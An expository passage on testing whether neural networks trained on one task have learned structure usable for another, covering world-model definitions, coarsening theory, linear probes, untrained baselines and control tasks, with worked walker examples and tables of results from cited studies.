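# Training a neural network on one task and querying it for another: what the test shows about learned structure

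## What does it mean to train a network on one task and query it for another?

A neural network can do a task well without anyone knowing what it has learned about the situation behind the task. A network that predicts the next turn of a taxi ride may contain something like a street map, or something much cruder that happens to produce the same predictions. To find out, researchers train the network on the first task and then test it on a different question whose answer depends on the same map. They have done this with board games, city streets and planetary orbits, but they disagree on what counts as passing.

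Much of the interest in this test comes from science. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) compare the hope that predictive networks will learn structure useful for other tasks to the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler's geometric rules predicted the planets' positions precisely but were of no use for other problems. Newton's laws gave the same orbits and also explained force and gravity, so they apply to the path of a cannonball too, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) adds. Researchers already apply predictive networks to chemical compounds that nobody has made and proteins whose folding nobody knows, where there are no known answers to check the predictions against. If a network has learned only rules like Kepler's, its accuracy on the training task is a poor reason to trust it on another.

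### Networks, tasks and states

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer's list is the output. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and their pattern is the network's representation of the input at that layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training by prediction needs no human labels, because the right answer is whatever comes next in the data.

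In a simple example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, but it cannot go left from 1 or right from 5. The network receives only the list of moves so far and must predict which moves are legal next. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on random walks of this kind, each 100 moves long.

The network first trains on the source task, which here is predicting the walker's legal moves. A query task is a different task used after training to test what the network has learned, such as deciding whether the walker is on an odd-numbered position. The answers to both tasks depend on the walker's position, which is the state. A world model, as Vafa and colleagues use the term, is a postulated set of states plus a rule that assigns one of them to every input. For the walker, the states are the numbers 1 to 5, and the rule is to start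 at 1, add one for each "right" and subtract one for each "left". The rule φ maps an input x to a state φ(x), and a task fits the world model if its answer has the form g(φ(x)) for some function g. The two tasks share φ and differ only in g.

### Two networks with the same perfect score

Two networks, A and B, could both predict the legal moves without error even if A's final representation holds the position and B's holds only "left end", "middle" or "right end".

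| Position | Legal next moves | Odd? | A's final representation | B's final representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | yes | 1 | left end |
| 2 | left, stay, right | no | 2 | middle |
| 3 | left, stay, right | yes | 3 | middle |
| 4 | left, stay, right | no | 4 | middle |
| 5 | left, stay | yes | 5 | right end |

B's three categories are enough for the source task but not for the odd-or-even query. B merges positions 2, 3 and 4, so anything that reads its final representation must give the same answer for all three. A description that merges several states is called a coarsening. B's coarsening groups positions that have the same legal next moves.

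B's failure would be easy to miss. On a long random walk in which every legal move is equally likely, the walker spends 3/13 of its time at position 3. Someone who reads B's final representation and answers "even" for "middle" and "odd" otherwise is wrong only at position 3, and so is right about 77% of the time, against 54% for always answering "odd". B's final representation doesn't distinguish 3 from its neighbours, but that score could be mistaken for partial knowledge of the position. The list of moves does determine the position, and B has to do something equivalent to counting rights against lefts to detect the ends, but the last layer doesn't retain the count.

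The score that researchers usually report is an even weaker test than perfection at the source task, since it measures only how often the network's top prediction is legal. All five kinds of network that Vafa and colleagues trained on the five-position line scored 1.00, but so would a network that always answered "stay", which is legal at every position. Nobody supposes the trained networks did that, but the score alone could not rule it out.

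Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a similar case: a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. They also trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, and the predicted turn was legal nearly every time. But the street map they reconstructed from the networks' output had streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets, and the networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeats the taxi experiment with four training methods. All four networks score 100% on legal turns, but their reconstructed maps differ in how well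 they match the city.

Two networks can also differ internally even when they give the same output for every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People bred the first on Picbreeder, a system in which users evolve images by selection, and the researchers trained the second in the ordinary way to draw the same picture. Changing one particular weight in the bred network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changing weights in the trained network mostly produces incoherent distortions. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that this difference matters when training resumes. When they repeatedly retrained such networks on part of an image, the bred ones preserved the rest of the picture far better,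 provided the new pattern suited the way the network had organised the old one. These are tiny networks that draw one image each, so the results show that such differences are possible but give little evidence of how common they are in large models.

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) report results closer to the case of A and B in *Beyond Task Success*. They trained networks on synthetic images, with and without an extra incentive to preserve a chosen set of distinctions, and every network reached a source accuracy of 1.0000. They then froze the networks and fitted new decision rules from very few labelled examples. The networks without the incentive averaged 0.6410 on the new tasks, and those with it averaged 0.6040. The gap was modest but had the same sign in all five paired runs, and it shrank to 0.0028 with full supervision. On a set of natural photographs, the networks with the incentive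 instead led by 0.1718, although source performance again nearly matched. Networks with equal source scores can therefore perform differently on new tasks, and which network does better depends on the new test.

### Three ways to put the query

With a readout, also called a probe, the experimenter freezes the network, runs many inputs through it and records the activations at some layer. The experimenter then trains a small separate model to predict the answer to the query from the recorded activations, and tests it on fresh inputs. This model is usually linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activations. It has to be small because a powerful model could work out the answer itself, even if the network had not. A common check is the untrained baseline, which applies the same readout to a randomly initialised network of the same design. However, a small model can miss information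 that the network does hold. Suppose A stores the position as a single number from 1 to 5. No weighted sum with a cut-off separates odd from even along that scale, so a linear readout would fail the query even though the network holds the position.

A causal intervention edits the activations in the middle of a run to test whether the output changes as predicted. An experimenter could change A's representation from "4" to "5" and check that "right" drops off the list of legal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe how earlier researchers found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews in a network trained to predict text. When they fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The best-known edits involve networks that play the board game Othello.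 Information can sit in a representation without the rest of the network using it, and an intervention can show whether it is used, while a readout cannot. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, therefore separates the question of whether a frozen readout can recover a quantity from the question of which route carries it, and tests the second by removing one stream of information at a time. The method is limited in the walker's case because changing A's "2" to "4" should leave the legal moves unchanged, so the source task's own output cannot confirm that the edit did anything.

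In the remaining method, a fine-tuning query, the experimenter trains the network further on a few examples of the query task and then studies how it extrapolates to other inputs. Many different rules fit so few examples, so the network's outputs on other inputs reflect its inductive bias, meaning the functions it tends to learn when the data allow many. Suppose the examples include one walk that ends at position 3, labelled "odd". A network that organises its input by position should extend the label to every other walk that ends at 3, however different the moves. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues repeats this over many small datasets and checks whether the extrapolations follow the postulated states. They prefer it to a readout because many different quantities may be readable from one representation, and a readout cannot show which of them the network will use on a new task.

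### Competing definitions of a world model

The term "world model" has several established meanings, and some of the disagreement in this field is about terminology. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), no definition is universally accepted. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the term usually means a learned model of how actions change the environment, together with a reward predictor, which the system uses for planning. Others apply it to video generators that do not model actions. Vakalis associates it with a training method in which one internal state must support reconstruction, memory and reward prediction at once. *Beyond World Models* (2025) adopts the conception it treats as prevailing, in which a world model consists of internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

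The important distinction for these tests is between a network's behaviour and its internals. In Vafa and colleagues' 2025 work, the experimenter specifies a world model before examining any network. The network counts as having learned that model if its behaviour on new tasks respects the postulated states, whatever its internals look like. Their 2024 definition was stricter about the source task and ignored new tasks. It counts a model as having recovered the world if the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. Vafa and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to identifying the correct set of legal next moves after every possible legal sequence, which Network B does.

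Li and colleagues look for a world model in a network's internal representation because they don't accept perfect behaviour as sufficient evidence of one. They point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game. They treat the network as a function that maps an input to an intermediate representation, and that representation to an output. The representation contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, can turn it into a simplified description of the world that produced the input. As in the 2025 definition by Vafa and colleagues, the description covers only states, not the effects of actions.

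A network can easily satisfy that much by accident, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the same description directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if the output does not already contain it, and "causal" if it determines some of the network's later behavior. Network A's position is emergent, because positions 2 and 3 have the same legal moves. But under a linear test it doesn't count as learned, because it is one plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts, which is a weighted sum of the input. The "learned" condition looks harsh here, but it stops an experimenter from crediting training with something that was already in the data.

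Network B has recovered the world by the 2024 definition. By Li and colleagues' definition, its last layer contains no model of the position, though an earlier layer might. It is harder to predict how B would perform in a fine-tuning query. Further training could leave the three categories unchanged, or it could alter the network so that the position passes to the last layer from the earlier layers, where B still counts rights against lefts.

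## When does one task force a network to learn what another task needs?

Network B can predict the walker's legal moves without error, even without distinguishing positions 2, 3 and 4, because the legal moves are the same at all three. To succeed at a task, a network has to separate only inputs that have different correct answers. Meng and colleagues build a theory of reuse on this observation, and the theory's central results can be proved in a few lines.

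### The coarsest state that is enough

Consider a set of tasks, each of which gives an answer for every input. Two inputs x and x′ belong to the same group if every task h in the set gives them the same answer, h(x) = h(x′). An input's group is its task-relevant state, and knowing it is enough to answer every task in the set for that input.

No coarser description is sufficient. Suppose a description s is sufficient, so that the answer to every task is a function of s(x). If s(x) = s(x′), then x and x′ have the same answer on every task, so they are in the same group. A sufficient description can therefore split groups but cannot merge them.

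Adding tasks to the set can split groups of inputs but never merge them, because two inputs that agree on every task in the larger set must also agree on every task in the smaller one.

| Tasks in the set | Groups of positions |
|---|---|
| Legal next moves | {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5} |
| Legal next moves; odd or even | {1}, {2, 4}, {3}, {5} |
| Both of these; left of the middle or not | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} |

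The source task and the odd-or-even query together still do not require a network to learn the full position. Positions 2 and 4 have the same legal moves and are both even, so a network could treat them as the same position and pass both tests.

Suppose a representation assigns identical activations to two inputs from different groups. At least one task in the set has different answers for the two inputs. Any readout that uses only the representation must give both the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least one of them on that task. A more powerful readout or more training examples cannot fix this.

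How much this lowers accuracy depends on how often the conflict arises. For each value of the representation, the best possible rule gives the most common answer and is wrong the rest of the time. B's "middle" is more often even than odd, so the rule in the earlier example was the best one, and no readout of B's final layer can beat its 77% accuracy on a long random walk.

These results only set a minimum on how much detail the network's representation must keep. The complete list of moves is detailed enough for every task, so a network that copied its input to its last layer would meet every condition so far without having learned anything.

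### Recurrent networks and transformers

Predicting legal moves is more demanding than the first row of the table suggests, because the network has to do it again after every move. Moving left from position 2 leads to position 1, where another "left" is illegal, while moving left from position 3 leads to position 2, where another "left" is legal. Similarly, a move to the right distinguishes 4 from 3. If the set of tasks includes "which moves will be legal after one more given move?", the task-relevant state is the full position. Whether the network must hold the position at every step then depends on how it passes information forward.

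A recurrent network reads the moves one at a time. It keeps only a list of numbers called the hidden state, and it computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the latest move. Suppose the hidden state were the same after a walk that ends at 2 and a walk that ends at 3. If both walkers then move left, the network computes the same new hidden state and predicts the same legal moves for both. But their legal moves differ after that move, so one prediction must be wrong. A recurrent network that predicts perfectly at every step must therefore have different hidden states for positions that have the same legal moves now but different ones after the same further moves.

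A transformer, the design behind most large language models, has no such bottleneck. At each step, a mechanism called attention lets it use activations from all earlier steps, so after the next "left" it can recount all the lefts and rights. Its final representation before that move only needs to hold which moves are legal at that moment, so a transformer could be like Network B and make no mistakes.

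Both halves of this argument can be stated generally using the idea of a belief state, which is a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past would. The walker's position is one example. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proves that a representation is a belief state if it yields the correct probabilities for the next item and if the next representation follows from the current one together with that item. These conditions suffice because one can predict an item, update the representation, and repeat to the end of the sequence. Ordinary transformer training rewards only the first condition, and the paper's method adds a penalty to enforce the second. For the other half, *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a model can predict the next item correctly even though the representation feeding its output is not a belief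 state. The same can happen when the model predicts several items ahead at once.

This argument is about what perfect networks must and need not do, not an experimental finding about trained ones. A transformer may keep the position in its last layer even if it doesn't need to. A recurrent network that makes occasional errors may merge positions, especially if the difference matters only rarely or much later. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for models trained further on rewards, although its small experiments show that the training objective also affects what each kind of network keeps.

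Some evidence suggests that transformers use this freedom. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from random processes whose hidden states they knew. In one process, every third symbol depends on the two random symbols before it. An ideal observer of this process moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. A linear readout recovered the arrangement of these states from the activations of all layers together, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). In another process, where different belief states give different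 predictions, the arrangement was still present in the final layer.

The network as a whole still held the information that its last layer lacked. Shai and colleagues suspect that optimal prediction requires this of any transformer, but they note that the proof for recurrent networks does not apply to transformers. Their processes had only three to five hidden states, so it's hard to say how far the pattern extends. Still, failing to read information from a transformer's last layer is weak evidence that the rest of the network lacks it.

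### Information that a new task cannot easily use

A representation can keep every distinction and still work badly for a new task. For example, Network A might store the position p for half of all walks and 6 − p for the other half, with nothing in the representation showing which code applies. Both codes are reversible, so someone who knew which code each walk used could recover every position. Otherwise, a stored "2" could mean position 2 or 4. An odd-or-even rule still works, because 2 and 4 are both even, but a rule for "left of the middle" fails.

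Meng and colleagues prove that, in general, a single rule can perform the new task without error if and only if any two inputs that might produce the same stored values have the same answer. They use the term coordinate consistency for the requirement that different codes not give the same stored values to inputs with different answers. Reversing the code for every walk would do no harm if the experimenter allows rules flexible enough to reverse it back.

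To test this, they applied reversible transformations to the frozen representations of trained networks, then fitted new decision rules from a few labelled examples. They call the average score low-shot reuse.

| Transformation of the frozen representation | Low-shot reuse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 |
| One, shared by all samples | 0.4099 |
| Two, unmarked | 0.3449 |
| Four, unmarked | 0.2679 |
| Eight, unmarked | 0.1836 |
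| Varying from sample to sample, unmarked | 0.0154 |
| Any of these, after the researchers undid it | 0.4096 |

The result was almost inevitable, because the researchers in effect encrypted the representation and withheld the key. It confirms that information can be fully recoverable but useless to a shared rule, but it gives no evidence that ordinary training produces anything so extreme. A milder version seems possible, such as a network that encodes the walker's position differently depending on the route taken, but the experiment doesn't test this.

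Their comparisons of networks trained with and without an extra incentive are more informative about ordinary training. The incentive was an additional objective to make a chosen state easy for a small readout to recover. The researchers discarded that readout before testing. The lead of 0.1718 on natural photographs came from nine pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes. Performance on the source task differed within those pairs by an average of only 0.0036. The lead was smaller, at 0.0768, when the source task was ordinary image classification.

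The extra objective slightly lowered reuse on the synthetic images described earlier, so it doesn't always help. According to the theory, it should help when the new tasks depend on the state it preserves. Meng and colleagues tested this with a state that could be match, mismatch or unknown. Each new task was to answer a question about the states of two inputs, such as whether at least one was a match or whether both were the same. The extra objective raised low-shot reuse by 0.1715, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0986 to 0.2591. With full supervision, the gain was only 0.0241, and the interval included zero.

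The gap closes as labels are added, so the impossibility result cannot explain it. More labels could not restore distinctions that the ordinary networks had lost. These networks probably kept most of the distinctions the tasks need, but in a form that required many examples to learn a new rule.

A further experiment varied how much detail the extra training target preserved. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into broader ones of five members each. At the lowest of five levels, the target did not distinguish between the five members, and at the highest it distinguished every one. Average reuse rose with each level, from 0.2670 to 0.3213 in one architecture and from 0.2811 to 0.3261 in another. The increase fits the theory, but about five percentage points is a small gain across the whole range. Either the networks at the lowest level already held much of the detail or the new tasks made little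 use of it.

Preserving more information can even make a restricted readout less accurate, as Meng and colleagues show with a small counterexample. One network stores two independent random bits, and another stores only whether the bits differ. If the new task is to say whether they differ, a linear rule can read the answer directly from the second network. Applied to the first, a linear rule gets at least one of the four combinations wrong, an error of at least 25%, even though the first network holds all the information in the second and more.

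### When a preference for simplicity recovers the hidden variables

A preference for simple functions is one thing that might lead a network to store its information in a convenient form. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that such a preference can be enough if the network is trained on the right mix of tasks.

In Zhang and colleagues' setting, d hidden bits generate each input through a reversible rule. The network receives only the inputs and learns tasks whose answers may depend on the bits in complicated ways. Zhang and colleagues say the network has learned "the world model" if it recovers the hidden bits or a simple transformation of them. Accuracy alone cannot guarantee this, because any reversible scrambling of the bits contains the same information, so a network could solve every task from the scrambled version.

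The theory measures simplicity by degree. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, any function of the bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. A single bit z₁ has degree 1. The product z₁z₂, which indicates whether two bits agree, has degree 2. The larger of two bits is ½ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½z₁z₂, also of degree 2. When a network first computes a representation and then answers from it, the theory adds the degrees of all the parts and assumes that the network settles on the solution with the lowest total degree.

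For a single task, answering directly from the input takes no more computation than first recovering all the hidden bits, because recovering them all includes work that the task doesn't need. With many tasks, the network computes a shared representation once and saves computation on every task that the representation makes simpler. Recovering d hidden bits takes at most d units of computation per bit, so the shared representation reduces total computation once the combined saving exceeds d².

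If the training tasks are drawn uniformly at random from all functions of the hidden bits, no representation makes them simpler on average than any other, because each scrambling of the bits simplifies some tasks and complicates others, and the effects cancel. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem therefore assumes a bias towards simple tasks. Each task is created by drawing a maximum degree k, where every value from 1 to d has some chance, and then picking a task at random from those of degree k or less. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution that fits them all recovers the hidden bits exactly, except that it may reorder them or flip their signs.

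The proof compares the true bits with a scrambled version of them. The representation is counted only once, so with enough tasks its contribution per task becomes negligible, and only the average degree of the remaining computation matters. Scrambling turns the set of tasks of degree k or less into another set of the same size. Any task added to the set has degree above k and replaces one of degree k or less, so the average can't fall. For k = 1, the average stays the same only if each scrambled bit is one of the original bits, possibly with its sign flipped.

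The theorem therefore relies on tasks of degree 1, the simplest of which just output a hidden bit. Zhang and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without them. Replace three bits z₁, z₂, z₃ by z₁, z₁z₂, z₁z₃. Since a bit multiplied by itself is 1, the product of the first two new bits is z₂, that of the first and third is z₃, and that of the last two is z₂z₃. Every task of degree 2 or less keeps a degree of 2 or less, so the scrambled version is no more complex than the true one. They conjecture that such cases become rare as the number of bits grows, but they have not proved it. As it stands, the guarantee needs some training tasks that reveal the hidden variables, which makes it much less surprising, although the network still has to find those variables among other tasks that may be much more complicated.

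Small experiments also support this. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on inputs generated from ten hidden bits, and a linear readout recovered the bits much more accurately after training on 64 tasks than after training on one. These networks used units that square their input, which suits a theory built on products. In preliminary tests, both the preference for low degree and the recovery of the bits depended heavily on the type of unit.

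The theory allows for this dependence on architecture, since products of bits may be simple for one network to compute and complex for another. If the architecture leaves the degree of every product unchanged, the recovery theorem still holds. For some architectures that change these degrees, the simplest solution is a scrambled version of the hidden bits. Ordinary networks fit polynomial curves well inside the training range but badly outside it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the units with ones that output either their input or its square, the networks extrapolated much better. The same change reduced a transformer's error in predicting how objects of unfamiliar sizes and speeds would move. Both tests measured extrapolation, so they support the idea that architecture matters but don't show that the networks recovered any hidden variables.

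If a network recovers the hidden bits, some new tasks become much easier. Zhang and colleagues consider a network trained only on inputs with few bits set to −1 and then tested on all inputs. For tasks that are sufficiently simpler in terms of the hidden bits, a network that has recovered them makes no errors on the test. The simplest direct solution has a mean squared error above 1, which is worse than always answering 0, since the right answers are +1 and −1. Other tasks become no easier, or even harder. For example, a representation of what a photograph shows may help a network answer questions about its contents but make it harder to predict one pixel's brightness.

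The degree of a task in the theorem depends on how the state is written in bits. Zhang and colleagues argue that restricting the theorem to bits loses little, since computers store all quantities as bits anyway, but the same state can be encoded in different ways. If four positions on a line are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, the last bit shows whether the position is odd or even, so that query has degree 1. If the same positions are labelled 00, 01, 11 and 10, the answer depends on whether the two bits agree, so the query has degree 2. "Recovering the hidden variables" therefore means recovering one particular encoding, the one in which the training tasks tend to be simple.

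The requirement that the rule be reversible is more restrictive for the tests in this field. It means that each setting of the hidden bits produces exactly one input. The walker's input is a list of moves, and many lists lead to position 3, just as many orders of play lead to the same board position. To fit the theorem, the hidden bits would have to encode the entire list. A network could then recover those bits perfectly and still have quite different representations of two walks that end at position 3, so the theorem does not guarantee that the network would extend a label from one walk to the other.

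## What does it show if the answer can be read out of a frozen network?

A readout is often the easiest way to query a network, since the experimenter only has to record activations and fit a small model to them. But a high score is hard to interpret, because the answer is usually already present in some form in the network's input, and the small model, rather than the network, may have extracted it.

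### Fitting and scoring a readout

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether some layer of the walker network separates odd positions from even ones. She runs several thousand random walks through the frozen network and records the layer's activations after each walk's last move as a list of numbers h. She labels each list "odd" or "even" and sets some walks aside for testing. She uses the rest to fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the weighted sum w·h + b is positive for odd positions and negative for even ones. The score is the share of test walks this rule classifies correctly, which she has to compare with the 54% she would get by always answering "odd".

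Reading answers out of larger networks involves more choices. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) averages each layer's activations over the whole clip and tries 20 settings of the fitting procedure. It then uses five-fold grouped cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been tested. Grouping keeps related clips in the same fifth, so a readout can't score well just because it was fitted on near-copies of the test clips.

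Most researchers start with a linear readout because a weighted sum can do so little. If it succeeds, the layer must already hold the answer in a nearly finished form. However, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that other researchers prefer larger readouts because a network may store a useful property in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Network A's single number from 1 to 5 was an example. If A instead stored the same information as five numbers, with a 1 in the slot for the current position and 0 elsewhere, a linear readout could answer the odd-or-even query perfectly by adding up slots 1, 3 and 5.

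A linear readout can also succeed on a layer that merely copies the input. The walker's position is a weighted sum of the input, so the readout can compute it from a copy of the list of moves. Odd-or-even is harder to get from the list, but a readout with its own hidden layer might learn to count the moves and check the parity. Hewitt and Liang state more generally that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough readout with enough examples can learn any task from it.

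### The untrained baseline

The simplest check is to compare the trained network with an untrained one, because even randomly initialised layers can make a linear readout considerably more powerful.

A linear readout may succeed on an untrained network after failing on the raw input, even though only the readout has been trained. For example, no linear rule can tell whether two bits, b₁ and b₂, differ. But many networks are built from units that output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One such unit might compute max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The sum b₁ + b₂ − 2·max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 1) is then 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A random layer has many units with random weights, and a linear readout can often combine them to the same effect.

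In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They used data from detectors that record the tracks of charged particles as three-dimensional point clouds. They trained networks of two designs on simple tasks, such as telling protons from alpha particles, then froze them and fitted linear readouts for other tasks. The ResNet has about 21 million weights and the PointNet about 84,000. The table gives the accuracy on two query tasks when the source task came from a different experiment with the same detector.

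| | Particle type and energy (three classes) | Three or four tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0.5632 | 0.5174 |
| ResNet, untrained | 0.8524 | 0.5205 |
| ResNet, trained | 0.9506 | 0.6267 |
| PointNet, untrained | 0.9955 | 0.8723 |
| PointNet, trained | 0.9967 | 0.8985 |

When the source task came from a different detector, the trained PointNet scored 0.9923 on the particle query, but the untrained network scored slightly higher. The high score alone is therefore not evidence of transfer between the two very different instruments.

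Wheeler and colleagues conclude that architecture supplies much of the useful structure. In all 16 of their linear comparisons, switching from always giving the most common answer to reading out an untrained network raised the score more than training the network then did. But they scored these comparisons in macro-F1, which averages performance over the classes and so heavily penalises always naming one class. The same pattern holds for accuracy in 14 of the 16 cases. The exceptions are the ResNets queried for three or four tracks, where the untrained network gains only 0.3 percentage points over the most common answer and training adds between 10 and 13, so nearly all of the ResNet's usable structure for that query came from training.

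### Control tasks

An untrained baseline tests whether training made a difference, but the readout could still be computing the answer itself. A control task is meant to measure how capable the readout is of doing that. Hewitt and Liang developed the idea on ELMo, a language network that produces a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. In the real task, a readout predicts each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a readout can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

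| Readout of ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three readouts do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Its low selectivity makes that score weak evidence about ELMo, though it doesn't prove that the readout memorised. Hewitt and Liang also found that the larger readout tended to tag "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, an error the linear readout made much less often. They suspect that the larger readout was combining two clues, a final "s" and a proper name, into a distinction of its own.

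Selectivity can also correct a misleading untrained baseline. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's basic word representations. On the real tags, a linear readout scored 96.3% from this network and 96.6% from ELMo's trained second layer. These scores alone suggest that training contributed almost nothing. But on the random tags, the readout scored 75.7% from the untrained network and 65.2% from the trained layer, because individual words were easier to identify in the untrained network. Identifying a word also helps a readout predict its real tag, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The trained layer reached about the same accuracy on the real tags with less help from word identity, which suggests that it held something more like grammar.

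This comparison relies on the control score reflecting the representation as well as the readout, which is also the method's main weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a readout that prompts the language network itself. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective readout in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the readout. A representation that makes words easy to identify will also make the control task easy, so selectivity isn't a property of the readout alone.

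A control also has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits readouts to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a readout could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states at the same point in the chain, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between a state and its success. The real readouts beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

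*Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a parity task close to the walker's odd-or-even query, with a control that shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. Control readouts scored about 0.50 and real ones at least 0.9997. That gap rules out a readout that relies only on how common each answer is at each step. It is weaker evidence against a readout that computes parity itself, because such a readout would also score perfectly on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem because its random labels are learnable. Each word keeps its tag when it reappears in the test sentences, whereas a long random walk almost never recurs.

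### Did the readout learn the meaning itself?

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, devised a test for this kind of case, where every input is new and the readout might be doing the computation. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each program followed five examples of the grid before and after running it. The network learned to write programs from such examples, and 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new examples were correct. Its training text never showed where the robot was partway through a program.

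They then fitted readouts to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle, after each instruction the network wrote. A linear readout scored 63.2%, one with one hidden layer 79.1% and one with two hidden layers 82.3%. Over the second half of training, readout scores rose with the network's success at writing programs. Scores from early in training were misleading because at one point the network wrote the same program of nine identical instructions whatever the examples, which left the readouts almost nothing to predict.

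The improvement from larger readouts could mean that the network stores the robot's situation in a complicated form, or that the readout is working out the situation itself. The network's input contains the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the activations might hold only a record of these. The readout could then learn what each instruction does and use the record to trace the robot's moves.

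Jin and Rinard reasoned that if a readout can interpret a mere record of the instructions under their real meanings, it should be able to do so equally well under different meanings. They changed what the instructions mean, recomputed the robot's situation under the new meanings, and fitted new readouts to the same activations. The new readouts scored lower than the originals, which is hard to explain if the activations held only a record of the instructions.

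A good alternative is as easy as the original to compute from the input but impossible to recover from the real state. In the walker example, suppose "stay" and "left" swap meanings, so that the position becomes one plus the number of rights minus the number of stays. Both positions are equally easy to compute from a list of moves, but the real position doesn't determine the altered one. A readout should therefore score equally well on both if the layer holds only the list, and much worse on the altered position if the layer holds only the real one. Swapping "left" and "right" would be useless as a test, because the altered position would be 2 minus the real one and a readout could get it from either kind of layer.

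Even a well-chosen alternative doesn't settle how much of the computation the network did. A layer could hold a full record plus a partial trace of the real state, and this would also produce a gap. Jin and Rinard's results for future states are another reason for caution. Their readout with two hidden layers scored 79.2% when predicting the robot's situation one instruction ahead, while assuming that the current situation would not change scored 83.9%. Two instructions ahead, the readout scored 77.3% and the simple rule 75.6%. The comparison favors the rule, which was given the true current situation when the readout was not, but it still makes the evidence that the network plans ahead look weak.

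### Training on one feature and reading out another

Most of these studies look for the state behind the source task. *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020), by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen, is an early direct study of queries that instead concern something the source task doesn't need. They built synthetic images whose shape, texture and colour they could vary independently, trained networks to classify one of these features, and fitted readouts for the others.

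Training made the target feature easier to read out and partly suppressed the others. The other features often remained readable above chance, but colour had been easier to read out before networks were trained on shape, which suggests that they hadn't learned it from that training. This fits the theory of coarsening, because training on shape allows a network to merge images that differ only in colour but doesn't require it to. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks mostly represented only one of them, usually the one that was easier to read out of the untrained network. So the features a network keeps depend on its initial state as well as on what the task requires.

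Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tried a similar query on networks that add numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Such networks are known for grokking, where they fit their training examples early but start answering new ones correctly only much later. The researchers froze networks at several stages of training and fitted a linear readout of the last representation to predict the difference a − b instead of the sum, using all 6,328 pairs in which a is larger than b.

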